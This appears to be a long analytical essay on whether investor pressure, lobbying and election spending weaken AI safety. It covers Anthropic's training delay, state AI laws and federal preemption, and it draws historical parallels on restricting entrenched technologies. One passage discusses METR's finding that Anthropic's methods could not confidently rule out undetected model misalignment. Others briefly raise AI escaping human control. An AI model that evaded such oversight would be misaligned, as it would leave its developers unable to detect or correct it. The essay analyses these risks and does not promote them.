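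Anthropic's latest act of restraint was to delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and make its models behave more reliably. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, eleven days after the company's listing. He said that no particular incident had prompted it and that it would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

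Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. Still, it is hard to argue that shareholders punish this kind of caution.

They may have thought the delay would lose little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Such a low estimate is plausible because much of AI's recent progress has come from better methods and from training after the pretraining stage. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research,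 and its rivals have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the new model harder to steal or easier to control, benefits that the estimate does not measure.

Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders cannot check the delay. Anthropic chose the original date, and it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The prospectus had already mentioned a pretraining delay of "more than a month" as a risk to the business. This makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Anyone who read the prospectus carefully also already knew about the delay, which is another reason not to read much into the share price.

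Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could be a much bigger sacrifice than starting training late, because the company earns most of its money from recent models and the pause affects products that are ready to sell. The cost depends on how long the pause lasts. Amodei has said that holding back Mythos for four months probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead. He also writes in his November essay that the company has given up revenue for its mission "at many points".

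OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is harder to interpret, because either caution or a weak market would explain it. Altman cited safety when he announced it in September, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A private company doesn't have to publish quarterly results, which might make it easier to hold back a model. But investors had also become less keen on OpenAI by the autumn, and the company kept seeking private money.

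### What outsiders and former staff think

Few outside groups have examined the adequacy of Anthropic's safety work as closely as METR. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) without anyone noticing. METR replied in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

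If limited capability keeps the risk low, each new model weakens that protection, and safety research has to replace it in time. This is worrying for a company that is speeding up. However, METR's review does not show that Anthropic spends too little on safety because of investors. The company might have the same gaps even with unlimited money, because nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment.

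METR also depends on the company it is judging. For its November study of Anthropic's research speed, four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR staff are due to get access similar to employees', but that Anthropic can decide how much they see. Commercial secrecy therefore weakens outside checks even when a company invites them.

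Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told NPR that AI systems were improving very quickly while "we don't yet know how to safely control them". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered NPR's request for comment. Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and Altman agreed with it. According to Digital Market Reports, by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

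People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and neither company has released enough information for outsiders to judge who is right. But both men had seen how decisions were made, so their views deserve some weight. Coxon, though, does not mainly blame investors for the race.

### Investors, rivals, customers and founders

Commercial pressure does work against safety at AI companies, but there is little evidence that investors in particular cause it. Rivals, customers and ambitious founders all create such pressure, and any one of them could be enough to explain a rushed release.

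Rivalry is the explanation with the most evidence. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to keep up with GPT-6 Astra, and it gave up its firmest safety commitment in February because competitors were "blazing ahead". The volunteers in the race game copied careless rivals even though the game had no investors. Customer demand is closely related, since a rival is a threat mainly when customers can switch to it. A company with no shareholders would still lose sales if its model were second best.

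Founders' ambition is harder to observe. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, so investors cannot easily order them to launch a model. If the company still cuts testing or safety spending, its founders either want to beat competitors or believe they have to. But they need investors to pay for future compute, and that may influence them even if no one gives an order.

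Google and Meta, which pay for AI out of their own profits, got lower grades than Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on outside capital, in the *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. If dependence on outside capital were the main problem, Google and Meta should be the more careful companies. The grades are old, and they partly reward companies for publishing more about themselves, but they don't support the idea that a company becomes safer when it doesn't need to raise money.

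Dated records of testing would provide better evidence. For each model, a company could register in advance how long it planned to test and then report how long it did. The likely cause would be investors if testing got shorter before funding rounds and quarterly results, competition if it got shorter after a rival's launch, and demand if it got shorter after the loss of a large customer. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could collect such records without publishing trade secrets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they are already meant to check figures such as the share of its compute used for safety.

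Pay and loan contracts would also help answer this question. Managers have a reason to launch early if their bonuses depend on this quarter's revenue, or if the company's loan becomes more expensive when sales fall short. Boards could seek exemptions for safety delays in both kinds of contract. Seeing whether investors would accept such an exemption, and at what price, would test fairly directly how much they mind waiting.

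Anthropic's listing offers another way to test whether investors squeeze safety spending. The company now has public shareholders and quarterly results, which it did not have in July, and it has promised to publish its compute figures regularly. A fall in safety's share of compute from 6% would not be enough to prove that shareholders caused it, because rivals have also been speeding up. A fall at Anthropic while the share held steady at OpenAI would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI faces the same competition but will remain private until at least 2027.

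## Does AI money change what legislators do?

A law that bound every company would remove much of the pressure to cut testing. But AI companies and their investors spend money to influence which laws pass. They have helped weaken several state bills, and some have gained close access to the Trump White House. But Congress has refused to pass the law many of them wanted most, which would override state AI rules, and their spending in the 2026 elections had few clear results.

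AI companies and their investors have four main ways to reach legislators: they lobby, spend on elections, exchange staff with the government, and warn that companies will leave places with strict rules.

### Lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government have to report their spending every quarter. Most of the 2025 figures below are from Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and the figure for Anthropic is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The second-quarter figures for 2026 are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The third-quarter figures are from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

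| Company | All of 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $6.0m | $5.9m |
| Nvidia | almost $5m | $1.25m | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $1.97m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | just under $3m | $1.2m | $1.53m |

The older technology companies still spend the most, but the frontier companies are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Over the same six months, the 11 technology companies and their trade associations that Issue One tracks raised their combined spending by only 10%, to $41.8 million.

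Venture firms spend less on lobbying, except for Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2025, it had reported spending slightly more that year than the venture industry's trade association, which had spent $1.4 million, according to The American Bazaar. General Catalyst had reported $500,000 and Sequoia $120,000. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million in the third quarter alone, though part of that went to lobbying on cryptocurrency and tax.

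Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports a much larger total of almost $130 million, which Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work in 2025. Some of the growth in such totals probably comes from existing lobbyists adding AI to the subjects they discuss. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, but two congressional staffers said they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, according to TIME's *Big Tech Is Dominating the AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington*.

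These sums are tiny for the companies that pay them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 of every $8,000 in revenue on lobbying. A company with far less money could have afforded that, so lobbying on this scale does not depend on record funding rounds.

Rising lobbying totals are also poor evidence of influence, because companies lobby more when the government threatens them. Anthropic's spending reached a record in the same quarter that the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its best models. The totals don't show what a company wanted, either. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists more than a dozen bills, on subjects from chip exports to children's safety, without giving the company's position on any of them. Anthropic supports some of the regulation that other companies oppose, so its lobbying can't be added to Meta's to measure the industry's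 opposition to rules.

### Staff, access and threats to leave

Some of the best evidence of influence concerns people who move between companies and government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Andreessen Horowitz, lists several. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at the firm for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for 16 years, runs the federal government's personnel office. Marc Andreessen sits on the president's science council. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal.

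The veto claim rests on one anonymous source, but the firm evidently had some influence. Bloomberg reported that it helped shape President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. It is harder to tell how much the firm changed Trump's mind, because he had campaigned on deregulation and would naturally hire people who favored light rules.

Staff also move from government to AI companies. One of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists used to be a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee, and the company has hired outside lobbying firms with ties to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Such people know which officials to call and what those officials worry about, and spending totals don't measure that knowledge.

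The threat to leave is the weakest of the four channels. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned at a December 2026 panel that some services might withdraw from states where complying becomes too difficult. A small company might do that, but a frontier company that stopped selling in California would lose a huge market. Moving its headquarters would not help if the law applied to everyone who sells there. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stayed in San Francisco since California passed its frontier safety law.

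### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first big electoral test of AI money. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it is spent on elections.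 That condition may have little effect, because a group that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The writer Molly White's independent tracker counts $79 million from all AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate seats. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

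White's tracker therefore leaves out races such as the one for governor of Florida. It also leaves out much of what AI investors give to other causes. By May 2026 Andreessen Horowitz had donated over $115 million to political committees, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. That included $47.5 million to Fairshake and, together with its founders, $12 million to Trump's super PAC. Gifts to a president's committee may help AI companies more than advertisements about AI do, but nobody can say how much of that money was meant to influence AI policy.

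### The campaign against Alex Bores

According to Sledge's analysis of official records, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

Bores lost in June, but that is weak evidence that the industry's money defeated him, because his supporters spent far more. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million helping him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the district may well get a representative who votes much as Bores would have.

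Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who thinks the $8 million Leading the Future spent attacking Bores helped him by making him better known. Bores finished only a few thousand votes behind.

Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the campaign. After the primary, many of OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from the group in October. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

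AI and cryptocurrency groups had already mostly lost in Illinois, where they spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries in March, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

### Why the win rates mislead

In November, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress backed by Leading the Future won (85%), as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted.

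Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. If, without the group's money, 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had a 50% chance, about 43 would win (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8). These odds are invented, but they show that a group with no influence on the results could easily have backed 41 winners. Public First's lower win rate doesn't prove that it failed, because a group that enters closer races should expect to lose more of them.

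Sledge found, shortly before election day, that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much safe seats can inflate a group's win rate. Fairshake's preferred candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

White had earlier combined AI and cryptocurrency money in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and found that the side it backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in one race, for the Senate in Ohio.

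The AI groups suffered their own big defeat in South Carolina. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

Graham might have lost even if there had been no AI money in the race. Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a national swing that reached other Republican strongholds such as Texas. That swing could also explain why other Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, so their defeats do not show that AI money hurts a candidate.

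Money is more likely to decide a close primary, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, who narrowly beat a challenger from the left. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so if the money decided the race, Public First kept a useful ally in Congress.

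Donors may not get the policies they want even if their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal rules to make sure AI develops "carefully and transparently".

### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, concludes that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear AI money.

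That is plausible, but the second question combines AI with data centres, which many people dislike because they raise electricity bills or spoil the neighbourhood. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by restricting construction, without legislating on model testing.

Voters also had few chances to choose between a candidate who wanted to regulate frontier models and one who did not. Even in Bores's primary, his main rival also wanted AI safety rules. Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who each wrote major state AI laws, won seats in the House, which is the clearest sign that regulation can be popular. But Public First helped both of them, and both are Democrats who ran in a very good year for their party.

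### California and New York

The industry has had more success changing the wording of state laws. Wiener's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and pay for yearly outside audits. Andreessen Horowitz paid one lobbying firm $129,750 to oppose it, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected.

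In August 2024, legislators softened the bill by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it the next month, arguing that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering how risky their uses were. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so Newsom could have found reasons for a veto without lobbyists.

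Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against this bill too, while Anthropic supported it. The change from testing and liability to disclosure suited the industry. It also followed the advice of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto, who had put most weight on transparency.

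New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature had passed it. The original version banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Revolving Door Project says lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others narrowed the law.

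Lobbying probably contributed, since the companies wanted these changes. But much of the new text follows SB 53, and a governor might reasonably prefer one standard for both states. Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws a few days earlier, which made an unusually strict law more likely to be challenged in court.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new law drops many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the old law. But Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about it when he signed it, and he asked legislators then to revise it.

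By 2026 the industry was no longer opposing every such bill. When Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which resembles the RAISE Act, an affiliate of Leading the Future supported it, while another group that includes Andreessen Horowitz criticised it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suspects the firm of hedging.

In California and New York, companies had to persuade only the governor, who could demand changes or refuse to sign. That may be why a few hundred thousand dollars of lobbying seems to have achieved more there than tens of millions in election spending. The companies still ended up with laws that several of them had fought.

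### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption is when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), it was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. The White House wanted preemption too, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so the industry had about as good a chance of getting it as it could hope for.

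| When | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Freeze on state AI laws in the federal budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A second attempt to attach preemption to another bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14365 | In force, but it cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a national law | Not law |
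| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft by one Republican and one Democrat | Gave way to the narrower FRONTIER Act, which has not passed |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Proposed only |

Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that Senator Ted Cruz's original proposal would have frozen state AI laws for ten years and taken federal funding from states that enforced them. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support and led the move to delete the freeze.

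The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the freeze, because Cruz himself voted to delete it once it was clear that it would fail. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* says the freeze could not have won even 50 votes, which is still a bad result after so much lobbying.

Republicans had their own reasons to resist federal limits on state AI laws. Texas and Utah have passed such laws, and AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes a law professor who thinks a federal law based on the White House framework could override parts of the Texas one. The framework would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection but says they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

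Trump's order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. Five months later, the Commerce Department had still not produced its list of objectionable laws, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Even without that list, the order can pressure state legislators. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. Fiefia withdrew the bill, has since won a state senate seat, and plans to reintroduce it.

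In Congress, the industry's allies have had to offer more each time they propose a freeze. The 2025 freeze gave the states nothing in return. The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act came with audits every six months for developers with revenue above $500 million and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

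The FRONTIER Act, by the same two sponsors, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, proposed another change in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, has not agreed to the change.

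Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass. The next Congress is therefore unlikely to pass a broad override of state laws, and a strict federal safety law is unlikely without Republican support.

Blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, and this explains the record at least as well as money does. Companies that opposed a federal testing law succeeded in preventing one, but with the same money and access they failed to get Congress to override state laws. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says overriding them gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

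### Bills that nobody introduces

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the industry has done better than this record suggests. Kak told the Financial Times in July 2026 that the companies had clearly lost the fight over state laws, but that little else in regulation had changed, partly because of the lobbying. On this view, lobbying works mainly by keeping strict rules off the agenda, so counting votes in Congress misses most of its effect.

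Election spending could work in the same way. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. The group had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough for only two more campaigns of that size, but hundreds of legislators could each worry about being a target. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

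This kind of deterrence depends on the group's reputation. Transformer argued in 2025 that there was little evidence Fairshake had ever swung an election, and that its influence came mostly from marketing. White thinks legislators have much less reason to fear the cryptocurrency groups after their losses in November, and the same should apply to Leading the Future. Legislators have also kept working on AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

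Money now supports AI regulation as well as opposition to it. In the elections, Public First, which supports regulation, outspent Leading the Future, which opposes it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about the elections when he complained in October that all the money was against regulation. A legislator who sponsors a safety bill can now hope for support, though they may still be attacked. But Public First also gets most of its money from the technology industry and promotes AI, so it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to stop frontier development. Anthropic loses little from laws like SB 53 because it already publishes the kind of safety plans they require.

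Researchers could test whether super PAC money deters legislators by comparing who sponsored AI safety bills before and after the super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. Retiring members of Congress have no reason to fear its spending, unlike members facing close primaries. If retiring members became more willing to sponsor such bills relative to members in close primaries, fear of the super PAC's money would be a likely cause. Fear of voters would be an unlikely one, because most voters distrust AI and would probably welcome the bills.

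## Are restrictions harder to impose once AI is in wide use?

Legislators may hesitate to restrict AI because restricting a popular product takes something away from the people who use it. If that reluctance grows with use, investors who pay for AI to spread quickly also make it harder to regulate, even if they never lobby or donate to politicians. This argument is good when a government would withdraw a product that people depend on and cannot easily replace, but much weaker when it would only add requirements to the product. For models that do not exist yet, the money already committed to them is a bigger obstacle to regulation than their users.

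### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so.
2. Once it is in wide use, the harms are plain, but changing it is expensive and slow.
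3. So a society rarely gets to control a technology at a time when control is both justified and cheap.

The original wording, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that by the second stage "control has become costly and slow", which is weaker than saying that control becomes impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that history refutes that idea. Rich democracies did clean up their cars, although they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. In the article's account, regulation usually lags behind and later catches up.

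Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. For AI, this cost depends on what people could use instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model is worth $50 a month to a user and the previous one is worth $45. If a government withdraws only the new model, the user loses $5 a month, but if it withdraws both, the user loses $50. AI as a whole can therefore be deeply entrenched even when no particular model is.

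The first premise fits AI only in part. Even a very new technology can do harm in familiar ways, as the UCLA article notes. People could foresee before ChatGPT that AI would be used for fraud. Loss of control over AI, however, would be a new kind of harm. People have warned of it for decades without being able to say how likely it is, and METR still could not rule it out at Anthropic in October 2026. For this risk, society now has the disadvantages of both stages, because the evidence is still weak and hundreds of millions of people already use AI.

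### Who would resist a restriction

Users are the most obvious source of resistance, since they would lose a service. They also bring AI into their workplaces. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic (2026), describes people who try Claude on their own and then "become advocates within their organizations".

Businesses have more to lose from restrictions than most individuals. The share of American businesses that use AI rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025. Some companies are now reorganising around it. The Indian IT company TCS is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and building products on it for banks and health care. A company like that would have to redo a lot of work if it lost access, and it can afford lobbyists. But it could usually switch to a rival's model, so it has much more reason to fight a rule that covers every model than one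 that covers a single model.

People who never use AI still have a stake in it through their savings. The New Republic reports that AI shares accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, and many American pensions are in funds that track the index. A rule that lowered the industry's expected profits would also reduce the value of those pensions. This mechanism depends more directly on investors than the others do, and it became stronger when SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares.

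Governments also depend on AI, though not necessarily on any one supplier. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department could do this partly because other companies sell similar models. A government would find it harder to restrict all of these companies, especially if rival states did not restrict theirs. Collingridge thought competition between countries made technologies harder to change, because each country concentrates on doing better with the technology it has and stops looking for alternatives.

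Finally, the investment itself may make AI harder to restrict. Collingridge identified four signs that a technology will be hard to change: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI data centres have all four. The models that run in them are far easier to change, since companies replace them every few months. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply, in which planners built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand, consumers used more electricity because it was plentiful, and the forecasts then seemed correct. Companies that reserve compute a year or more ahead, and then have to find customers for it, could easily repeat this pattern.

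### Uber grew first

Some companies set out to become hard to restrict. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react, and then asks its users for political support.

Their main example is Uber, which in effect ran a taxi service in cities that strictly limited the number of taxis. It often chose growth over profit. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25% and paid its drivers the difference. The passengers it gained this way were also voters who might complain if the city banned Uber.

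In the summer of 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of Uber's cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait and sent them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible and hired a team of lobbyists. Pollman and Barry report that within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

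New York's council eventually acted in August 2018, when it froze new licences for ride-hailing cars for a year and ordered minimum pay for drivers. Uber was much bigger by then, but its growth had also worsened traffic and left many drivers badly paid, so more people wanted a rule. Uber's early growth delayed the restriction by three years and made it milder, since the council took none of the existing cars off the road.

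Letting users resist restrictions may also have benefits. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that companies like Uber can create opportunities for democratic feedback. Angry passengers told officials about concerns that the old taxi rules had ignored. The argument is less convincing for AI, because an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who never chose to use the technology.

Like Uber, frontier AI companies use investors' money to grow quickly and give away a version of their product. Some of their investors know the strategy well. Pollman and Barry quote Marc Andreessen repeating a lawyer's advice that regulators would fight over who got to regulate bitcoin and that "VC's job is to sneak through the fight". But few laws stood in the way when AI companies launched their products, so the companies did not need to change any. They have more to gain from preventing new rules, though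 Anthropic has asked for some.

### Leaded petrol, ozone and tobacco

Governments have restricted several products long after people came to rely on them. The delays varied enormously.

| Product | Serious warning | First binding limit | Near-total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in American spray cans | 1974 | 1978 (4 years) | 1978 (4 years) |
| CFCs in all uses, rich countries | 1974 | 1987 treaty (13 years) | 1996 (22 years) |
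| Leaded petrol for American road vehicles | 1925 | 1973 (48 years) | 1996 (71 years) |

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from nearly all spray cans four years later, because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. Refrigerator manufacturers had no easy replacement. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and tightened the treaty as chemical companies developed substitutes. CFCs stayed in use more than five times as long where they were hard to replace. The delay did lasting damage, and the World Meteorological Organization does not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level until about 2066.

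Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and made engines run more smoothly. Public health scientists warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Few people depended on leaded petrol then, and engineers already knew that alcohol had a similar effect, so wide use cannot explain why the government let sales continue. Poor knowledge of lead's effects is a better explanation. Genus and Stirling describe how one scientist, Robert Kehoe, came to dominate research on lead in the 1930s and produced a mistaken safe limit. Much of his funding came from the industry.

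The substitute also mattered when leaded petrol was phased out. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975, so car makers needed unleaded petrol. By then, leaded petrol had already done great harm. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or two to three points per person.

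People addicted to tobacco had no good substitute for it. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in 1950, yet cigarettes are still legal in almost every country. Governments instead required warnings, taxed cigarettes, and limited advertising and where people could smoke. The share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to a little over 10% today, though smoking still kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

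These cases suggest that a widely used product is easiest to ban when people can replace it cheaply, and that a government can still do a lot when they can't. They are less reassuring about harm that happens quickly. The UCLA article says that letting controls catch up later works only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Lead poisoned people slowly, so governments had decades to correct their mistake. They might not have that long if an AI escaped human control.

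The Kehoe case also has a parallel in AI, because most of what people know about the dangers of frontier models comes from the companies that build them or from evaluators whose access those companies control.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw leading AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for selected customers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter meant that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for all users.

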